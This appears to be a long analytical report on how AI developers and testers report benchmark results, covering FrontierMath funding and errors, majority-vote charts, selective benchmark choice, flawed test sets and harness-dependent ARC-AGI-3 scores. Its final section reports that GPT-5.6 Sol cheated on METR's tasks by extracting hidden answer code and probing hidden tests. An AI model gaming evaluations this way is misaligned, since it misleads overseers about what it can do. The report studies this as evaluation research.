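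ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at its high setting. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The easiest tasks tended to finish first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would reduce the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, although it would have been accurate to report that o3 solved 82% of the tasks it answered.

A similar gap for o3-mini suggests that the change of model doesn't fully explain o3's gap. OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. According to TechRepublic, Epoch ranked o3-mini below o4-mini, which means it scored no higher than 19%. If OpenAI tested the same o3-mini that it sold, the gap must have come from differences in the harness, the amount of computing or the problems. All three probably contributed to o3's gap along with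 the change of model, but outsiders can't measure how much each contributed without access to the December version.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The Decoder's headline called FrontierMath an "independent math benchmark". Most readers would take this to mean that no company taking the test had paid for it or seen the answers. Live Science had said in November that the problems were new and so could not have been in any model's training data.

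OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

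Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The funding became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its record score, and Epoch explained the ownership and access later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch accepts some of the blame, since its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

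People who read about FrontierMath in November had not been told about OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems, so they could reasonably infer that the benchmark was independent. That inference was wrong, but whether they were also wrong to trust OpenAI's score depends on what OpenAI did with the problems.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and argues that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". A verbal promise is a poor safeguard, but the scores can still be informative if OpenAI kept it.

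Epoch AI can check for memorisation by comparing a model's results on problems OpenAI has seen with its results on problems Epoch has held back. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI didn't have. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

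These results show no clear sign of memorisation, but the test is weak. The main set has only 53 held-back problems, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from scores about 5 points higher on the held-back problems to 25 points higher on the others. The results also can't rule out memorisation by the December version of o3, because Epoch had not finished the held-back set when OpenAI tested it.

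A developer can also benefit from access to a test without training on its problems. If it knows what kinds of problem are in the test, it can choose tools and settings that suit them, which rivals without access can't do.

### FrontierMath after its corrections

FrontierMath also had many more errors than its users knew. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The review began after OpenAI found more mistakes than expected, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked.

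Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The page states near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected problems, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong in each test. These errors would help explain the gap only if they lowered o3's score more in Epoch's test than in OpenAI's.

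Recent models solve most of the corrected problems. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, both on Epoch's standard harness, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, rounded up from 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, because AI models had solved every problem in it at least once. 量子位 explains that this count includes any success by any model on any attempt, so it doesn't mean that Astra can reliably solve every problem.

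### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model with a 25% chance of solving a task on each independent try has about a 68% chance of solving it at least once in four tries. Extra tries usually help less than this, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Epoch measured how much GPT-5 gained from repeated attempts by running it 32 times on FrontierMath's main set. It solved an average of 29% of the problems in a single run, 39% at least once in four runs and 46% at least once in 32. If it had a 29% chance of solving each problem in every run, it would have solved 75% at least once in four runs. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

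Epoch found that o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once in 20 runs, roughly twice the share it solved in a single run. To go from 10% to 25%, o3's score would have to rise by a factor of two and a half. If extra attempts helped o3 about as much as they helped o4-mini, repetition alone probably can't explain o3's December score, even if OpenAI could pick out the correct answer every time it appeared.

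A user usually can't do that. Four tries may give her four different answers, and a right answer among them is little use unless she can check them. A majority vote avoids this problem by choosing the most common answer. This improves accuracy when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, even if the model is wrong most of the time, but reduces it when the model keeps making the same mistake. The table gives approximate chances for a single question, assuming independent tries.

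| How the model answers the question | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right by a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Right 25% of the time, with no wrong answer above 5% | 25% | 68% | 99% |
| Right 25% of the time, with one wrong answer at 40% | 25% | 68% | 6% |

In the last two rows, the model is equally accurate on a single try, but a vote makes it almost always right in one case and almost always wrong in the other.

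### Grok 3's missing bar

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 and marketed it as the "world's smartest AI". xAI's chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, showed two versions of Grok 3 beating o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model. OpenAI employees soon pointed out that the chart left out o3-mini-high's majority-vote score, according to *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025). Grok's highest scores used majority votes over 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures.

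| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

Grok 3's score with voting is 6.7 points higher than o3-mini-high's single-attempt score, but when both models get one attempt, Grok 3 is 9.3 points behind. Voting also reversed the order of xAI's own models. Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on single attempts but lower after voting. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score, so it might also have raised o3-mini-high to Grok 3's level or above, but readers could not tell from the chart.

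Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own. Tech Edition (2025) notes that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with one another. Such a chart may exaggerate OpenAI's progress, but it is less likely to mislead someone choosing between companies. xAI's chart compared companies, and neighbouring bars usually measure the same thing, so readers could reasonably infer that Grok 3 was better at these problems under equal conditions, when it actually did worse on single attempts.

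The bars were also less precise than they looked, because each AIME exam has only 15 questions. A lead of 6.7 points is one question, or two if xAI used both of that year's exams.

Google had already compared models under unequal conditions in December 2023, when it introduced Gemini Ultra by comparing it with GPT-4 but prompted the two models differently. Chan describes a related problem with an older Google model, PaLM, which scored 69.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often made PaLM's worse. Chan writes that PaLM is now generally considered the weaker model for most uses. PaLM's higher score was misleading because customers could prompt GPT-3.5 in a way that suited it better.

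### A ceiling or a product

A high-compute score can be a fair measure of what a model can do. If o3 solved a quarter of FrontierMath with a great deal of computing, it had abilities that a test with less computing would have missed. Researchers and officials who want to anticipate future capabilities need to know about such results. OpenAI's December score was a good forecast, since GPT-5 scored between 25% and 29% in Epoch's own tests by October 2025. Epoch similarly argues for counting the problems that any model has ever solved, because if a model sometimes finds the right idea, its successor may find it reliably.

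The same score is a poor guide for buyers. Epoch advises people who want to use a model on problems like these to consider its score on a single run. In October 2025, the best single-run score was 29%, while models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. A buyer who relied on the larger figure would have expected about twice as many solutions as they were likely to get.

Much of this conflict disappears when a developer sells the high-compute version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, compute-intensive options that users could select in ordinary web apps. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems when Epoch ran it on its usual harness. Such a score is fair to buyers if the developer states the price beside it, because they can decide whether the extra computing is worth paying for. Chen's figure described a system that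 OpenAI's customers could not buy in December or when o3 came out.

Even when there is good reason to report a model's best performance, it is unfair to compare it with another model's ordinary performance, as xAI did. Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same budget. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* allowed each of five AI systems $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, solved two.

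## The benchmarks highlighted in 139 model releases of 2025

A developer can give every model the same compute, harness and number of attempts and still mislead readers through its choice of benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements included 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

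### What the developers highlighted

The 11 developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Baack and colleagues chose them for their results on Chatbot Arena and their place in Stanford's list of notable models. They read only the main announcement of each model, not system cards or research papers, because they wanted to know what developers advertise to the public. They found no benchmarks in 27 of the 139 announcements.

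The most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most common, a translation of the MMLU exam, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time. A buyer who compares two models from their announcements alone will therefore often find few benchmarks in common. The researchers usually counted variants of a score, such as single-attempt results, as the same benchmark, so even scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable.

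In other respects these counts probably overstate the difficulty. A developer can run its rivals' models on a benchmark that no rival has highlighted, as OpenAI did for many rows of its GPT-6 Astra table, and readers can then compare the models. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks appeared and how developers described them, but not the scores. The counts also cover only one year, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during that year. A benchmark highlighted in one release in December 2025 and ten more in 2026 would still count as appearing in a single release.

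Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly written. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own, and just over half of the 36 were new in 2025. A company that writes a test knows what its model does well, and its rivals have had no time to prepare for the questions. But companies also have good reasons to write tests. For instance, OpenAI built its Chrome test because Astra might have memorised an older one. Who wrote a test matters less if outsiders can run it and the announcement names its author.

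None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or how well a model resists hidden instructions meant to hijack it. Developers usually put such results in system cards, so they may still have run these tests. But someone who reads only the announcements learns almost nothing about safety from the benchmark scores.

### How choosing rows creates a lead

Suppose models A and B each have a 70% chance of solving any task on any of 30 benchmarks, and each benchmark has 100 tasks. On a single benchmark, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 6.5 percentage points. Ignoring ties, each model will win about 15 benchmarks by chance, with an average lead of 6.5 × √(2/π), or about 5.2 points.

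A's developer now publishes only the 15 rows in which A scored higher. Every published score is correct, and A leads by 5 points on average. If the developer had picked the 15 benchmarks before testing, A would have had only one chance in 32,768 of scoring higher on all of them by luck. A reader who takes the rows for a fair sample will therefore rule out luck and conclude that A is better.

With all 30 rows, the average difference would have a standard error of only 1.2 points, and most readers would correctly see a tie. If A's developer keeps only A's ten largest wins, A has a false lead averaging about 7 points. If it keeps only the five largest, the false lead grows to about 9. The arithmetic is much the same as when a developer picks the best of many private variants on Arena, except that here the developer picks among tests.

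Larger benchmarks shrink only the part of a lead that comes from luck. Suppose instead that A and B are equal on average, but the true difference between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows A's average lead in the rows it wins.

| | 100 tasks per benchmark | 1,000 tasks per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good on every benchmark | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |
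| Equally good overall, with different strengths | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |

In the bottom right cell, most of the lead in each row is real, and a buyer who needs the ability that row measures benefits from knowing about it. She is mistaken only if she concludes that A is the better model overall. The developer encourages that mistake when it writes "our most capable model yet" or "beats its rivals" above the table.

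### Withheld results and innocent reasons

Baack and colleagues can't say whether any of the 11 developers did this. Their data cover only what the companies published, and nobody outside the companies knows which other tests they ran. A developer that ran 30 benchmarks and hid 15 would look the same in the data as one that ran 15 and published them all.

There are also innocent reasons for the variety. The models were different products, and developers of text-only models have no use for the roughly one-fifth of the 231 benchmarks that test how well a model understands images, audio or video. Other benchmarks test new abilities, such as strategic planning, in which a model has to work out and carry out the steps towards a goal. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks came out in 2025. Developers also have reason to drop a test once most models do well on it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which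 introduced the benchmark of that name, cites scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason the field needed harder questions.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". The variety of benchmarks only weakly supports this, since honest developers with different products would also highlight different benchmarks.

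Outsiders could test whether developers choose benchmarks by their results, at least when the benchmarks are public and the models are released. They would run each model on the benchmarks its developer left out and compare its rank there with its rank on the highlighted ones. If a model regularly ranked lower on the omitted benchmarks, that would suggest its developer had selected for good results. If the ranks were similar, the innocent reasons for the omissions would seem more likely.

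### One test under several names

The labels that developers give to benchmarks are better evidence for Baack and colleagues' conclusion. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its creators describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning". xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba at various times listed it under instructions, "post-training" or just "text".

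The remaining 46.3% aren't all misleading. Some of those announcements may have given no label, and programming does take reasoning. But if one developer's "reasoning" score comes from programming problems and another's comes from science questions, comparing them doesn't show which model reasons better, even though both labels are defensible. Readers have good reason to assume that the same word refers to the same thing, particularly when both scores come from the same company.

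A test can also be much narrower than its label. In 74.5% of the announcements, developers highlighted at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%). Its questions were meant to be ones that non-experts can't answer with a web search, so that researchers could study how people might supervise an AI system whose answers they can't check. Another of the five, Humanity's Last Exam, is 41% mathematics and 9% humanities and social sciences, so a historian who chooses a model for its score on that exam is relying mostly on its performance in mathematics and science.

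Both tests were designed so that nobody could simply look up the answers, and the Humanity's Last Exam team thought this would stop models from relying on memory. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. The objection seems right, because an obscure medieval bishop's middle name may be impossible to find online, yet someone who happens to know it can give it without any reasoning.

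Researchers who build benchmarks often don't resolve this problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led team had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025). They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

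Bean and colleagues use the AIME, the most popular benchmark of 2025, as an example. Students sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is therefore little evidence of how well the model handles large numbers, which language models often get wrong.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though they think some of the rise in scores came from models having seen the questions. Treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning" is a problem because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well. A wrong answer gets the same mark whether the model misread the question or reasoned badly. They recommend measuring these skills separately and analysing the errors.

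Their review has limits. A single expert did the main coding for most papers, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two experts reviewed. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the tests that companies publish themselves, which made up a growing part of the 2025 announcements. It also describes what researchers wrote about their tests, and a test can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is.

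Branford and Kraft overlook this last point when they cite the review as showing that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Their own list of concerns is more helpful. Besides poor validity, it includes data that over-represent some groups of people and places, scores that come to be accepted as facts, exaggerated claims of human-like ability, and gaming. They count training a model on examples that closely resemble a test as a form of gaming, because it raises the model's score by more than its general ability, even if the model never sees the actual questions.

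### Humanity's Last Exam after the error report

A developer that highlights a benchmark also implies that the benchmark is sound. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI research assistants, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explained that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

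Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after this review, and they infer that criticism does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. The exam came out in January and the review about midway through the year, so about half of the mentions would have come after the review if developers had used the exam at a steady rate. Developers clearly didn't abandon the exam, but the figure can't show whether they had read the criticism or whether any of them warned readers about it.

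The errors also had the unusual effect of lowering scores. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, so if the 29% rate held for all of those questions, about 5% of the exam's answers would be wrong, and other subjects have errors too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight models on a corrected version, where they scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. Readers who took a score on the original exam at face value therefore tended to underestimate the model, which did not benefit the developer. Rankings are less certain, because the errors may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. A near-perfect score on the original would be a warning sign, because the model would have had to match the exam's wrong answers.

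### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, and the fourth among models that outsiders can't download. OpenAI introduced it in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a cleaner version of an older test, with tasks that people had checked. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem that users reported in one of 12 Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project passes automatic checks. Baack and colleagues mistakenly list SWE-bench Verified as new in 2025, which inflates their figures for how quickly developers adopted that year's benchmarks.

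Testers don't always run all 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch uses the 484 it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 80% of those solves about 387. On the full set it would score between 77.4% and 80.6%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it solved. Epoch discloses the number of tasks, but few readers would adjust for it when comparing its score with a developer's. The range of about 3 points is half the rise in the best score over the six months before February 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

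That slow progress made OpenAI suspect its own benchmark, so it audited the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%) that models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also warned that models had learned from the published problems and solutions during training. It withdrew its support for the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

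These percentages imply that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. Honest scores could be higher if some correct solutions passed by luck. Still, the figures suggest that much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks where remembering the published solution could help a model more than programming well.

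When a 2025 announcement showed one model at 78% and another at 80%, the second may have been slightly better at fixing software, as readers would naturally have concluded. At that level, the gap could also have come from remembering more of the tasks from training or from a few tasks with faulty checks. Readers could not have known this, and perhaps the developers didn't either. The company that wrote the test audited it and published the result, which is a point in favour of benchmarks that developers write themselves. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

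### Fixing the list of tests in advance

A developer could prevent most row selection by publishing its list of benchmarks before it tests a model, along with the harness, the settings and the number of attempts, and then reporting every result on the list. It could still add tests for new abilities or drop a faulty one if it told readers what it changed and why. In the example of A and B, A would win about seven or eight of 15 benchmarks chosen this way.

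Medicine has decades of experience with this remedy. When researchers register a trial, they state in advance which outcomes they will measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers then report those outcomes. They compared each of the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with its earlier protocol or registry entry.

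The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their registered secondary outcomes. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 departed from the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorse. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter they received.

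Some editors replied that trials can't be perfectly planned and that researchers must be free to make changes. This is true, but the guidelines allow changes that researchers declare and explain, and Goldacre and colleagues had counted declared changes as correct.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled the results of 70 articles and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. That estimate includes changes the researchers disclosed, so the share that could mislead readers is smaller.

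Researchers who switch outcomes also tend to do so in favour of statistically significant results. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 registered studies that observed patients without assigning them to treatments. Researchers had switched outcomes in 60 of them and explained why in only two. Of the 57 studies whose switches the reviewers could assess, 44 had switched in favour of significance. The pattern is weaker in randomised trials of treatments for digestive and liver diseases, where *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 32 of 56 discrepancies favoured significance.

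Reminding people of the registered plan doesn't seem to be enough to make papers follow it. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave peer reviewers at 13 journals a sheet with each trial's registered primary outcome. Of the trials the journals accepted, 40% reported a primary outcome that matched a clear, timely registration, compared with 38% before the reviewers had the sheet.

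Researchers can still switch outcomes after registering a trial, but registration lets outsiders catch the switch. Goldacre and colleagues could count the missing outcomes only because the researchers had named their outcomes beforehand. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, while comparing a developer's list with its published table would take minutes.

The remedy would be easier to cheat in AI, however. A trial takes months or years and leaves a dated record of its patients, but a developer can run public benchmarks in private and then "register" the ones its model did well on. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish its list of benchmarks before it finished training the model, or let an independent tester choose the benchmarks and run the same ones for every company. The tester could also publish results the developer left out, without needing its permission.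 Goldacre and colleagues relied on journals to publish their correction letters, and most never appeared.

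## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model on one day

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the independent non-profit that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the same day. The foundation confirmed OpenAI's figure but also reported a score that OpenAI had left out, 62.7% on the same games with different software around the model.

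### How the games work

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help a player much. The public can play 25 of the games, and ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, its "semi-private" set.

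The score depends on both how many levels the model finishes and how few actions it takes. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the human. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't in itself lower the score.

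This makes 62.7% easy to misread as the share of games Astra solved. A model that finished every level but always took 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. A model that played five-level games efficiently but always failed the last level would score about the same, at most 67%.

The human benchmark is also easy to misread. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this is not an average score. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but someone who sees its 99.9% next to "humans: 100%" may think it has only just caught up with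 an ordinary person.

### Why the software changes the score

A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends it again. In July, OpenAI described how ARC Prize's usual harness handled each turn:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier moves and replies.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply containing its next action and any notes.
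3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 grids.

ARC Prize now calls its minimal set-up the Standard harness. The alternative, the Provider Adapter harness, uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning and returns it on the next turn, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction.

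Suppose that on move 30 a model works out that pushing a red block onto a blue square opens a door. With the Standard harness, it has to write this down in its reply or work it out again on move 31. If the note and the moves that led to it drop out of the record, the model may have to repeat the experiment. Each repetition uses extra actions, which sharply lower the score under the squared formula. OpenAI found that retained reasoning and compaction together raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while Sol wrote a sixth as much.

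ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. At the "none" setting the model presumably had little private reasoning to lose, so much of that gain probably came from compaction. On the Standard harness, "none" unexpectedly beat "low", possibly because a model that can't reason privately does so in its reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

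The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run, because the model retained its plans and didn't have to keep reconstructing them.

### How 99.9% reached readers

OpenAI states in its opening paragraphs that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down lists that score in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI does not mention in the footnote that the other two scores came from the Standard harness, or that Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

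Readers could reasonably take the row to mean that Astra scored 92 points higher than Sol under comparable conditions. The difference was 55 points on the Standard harness. It was about 62 points with OpenAI's settings for both models, if Sol would score about the same on the private games as the 38.3% it scored on the public ones. Readers who did so were right that Astra was far better than Sol, but they overestimated the improvement by roughly half to two-thirds.

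OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, since it had published Sol's results with them five weeks earlier. Hacker News user intenex quoted a note from the Astra scorecard in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the new harness. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI knowingly put 7.8% in the table when it had a fairer comparison available, though that doesn't prove that anyone wanted to mislead.

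OpenAI meanwhile welcomed readers to "the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person's mind can. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had warned at its launch that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

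But ARC Prize contributed to the confusion. OpenAI's announcement quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence, the 96% of levels, comes from the Provider Adapter runs, but the quotation doesn't mention the harness.

Journalists reported the two scores differently. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower score first. Willison led with 99.9% but explained the harness in the same sentence. EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in its headline, but almost eight weeks after the launch. The Next Web compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without any caveat, and later admitted this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

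That headline goes too far in the other direction. The same two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, so most of the rise to 99.9% must have come from the better model. The article itself is more careful and calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% "an enormous jump".

### A product or a model

OpenAI has a good case for the higher figure. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, and any developer can switch them on. On this view, a test with the settings off measures a product that nobody would choose to use. The Standard harness also seems a little unfair for comparing the model with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before.

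ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it worried that their human designers would do the model's thinking. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also built a harness that replays human solutions, which its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on the public games. This worry hardly applies to OpenAI's adapter, because it contains no strategy for the games and Astra scored 99.9% with it on games that ARC Prize had kept private.

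The argument for the lower figure is that it can be compared with earlier scores. The best score in March 2026 was Opus 4.6's 0.5%, followed in the summer by Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, all with ARC Prize's minimal set-up. Astra scored 62.7% with the same set-up. A chart that ended at 99.9% instead would show the record more than tripling after Opus 5, when under constant conditions it roughly doubled. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down.

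The higher figure is also weak evidence that Astra is better than its rivals, because they might gain from better software too. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Nvidia's harness may have given more help than OpenAI's, but the result shows that Opus 5 could do better than 30.2%.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had told The Decoder in July that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue", but that this was acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". OpenAI's row for Astra doesn't meet that standard, because it gives the settings for only one of its three columns and no costs.

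The same article by The Decoder contains a less obvious mismatch. It reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol had played the public games and Opus 5 the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier and its current testing policy describes them as harder.

Both figures are sound, and each measures something reasonable. OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 99.9% is accurate and, with the harness named, fairly informative. But the row that sets that score beside scores from a different test is misleading.

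### A report that printed three answers

In June, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a harder problem in estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can run.

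Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
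|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
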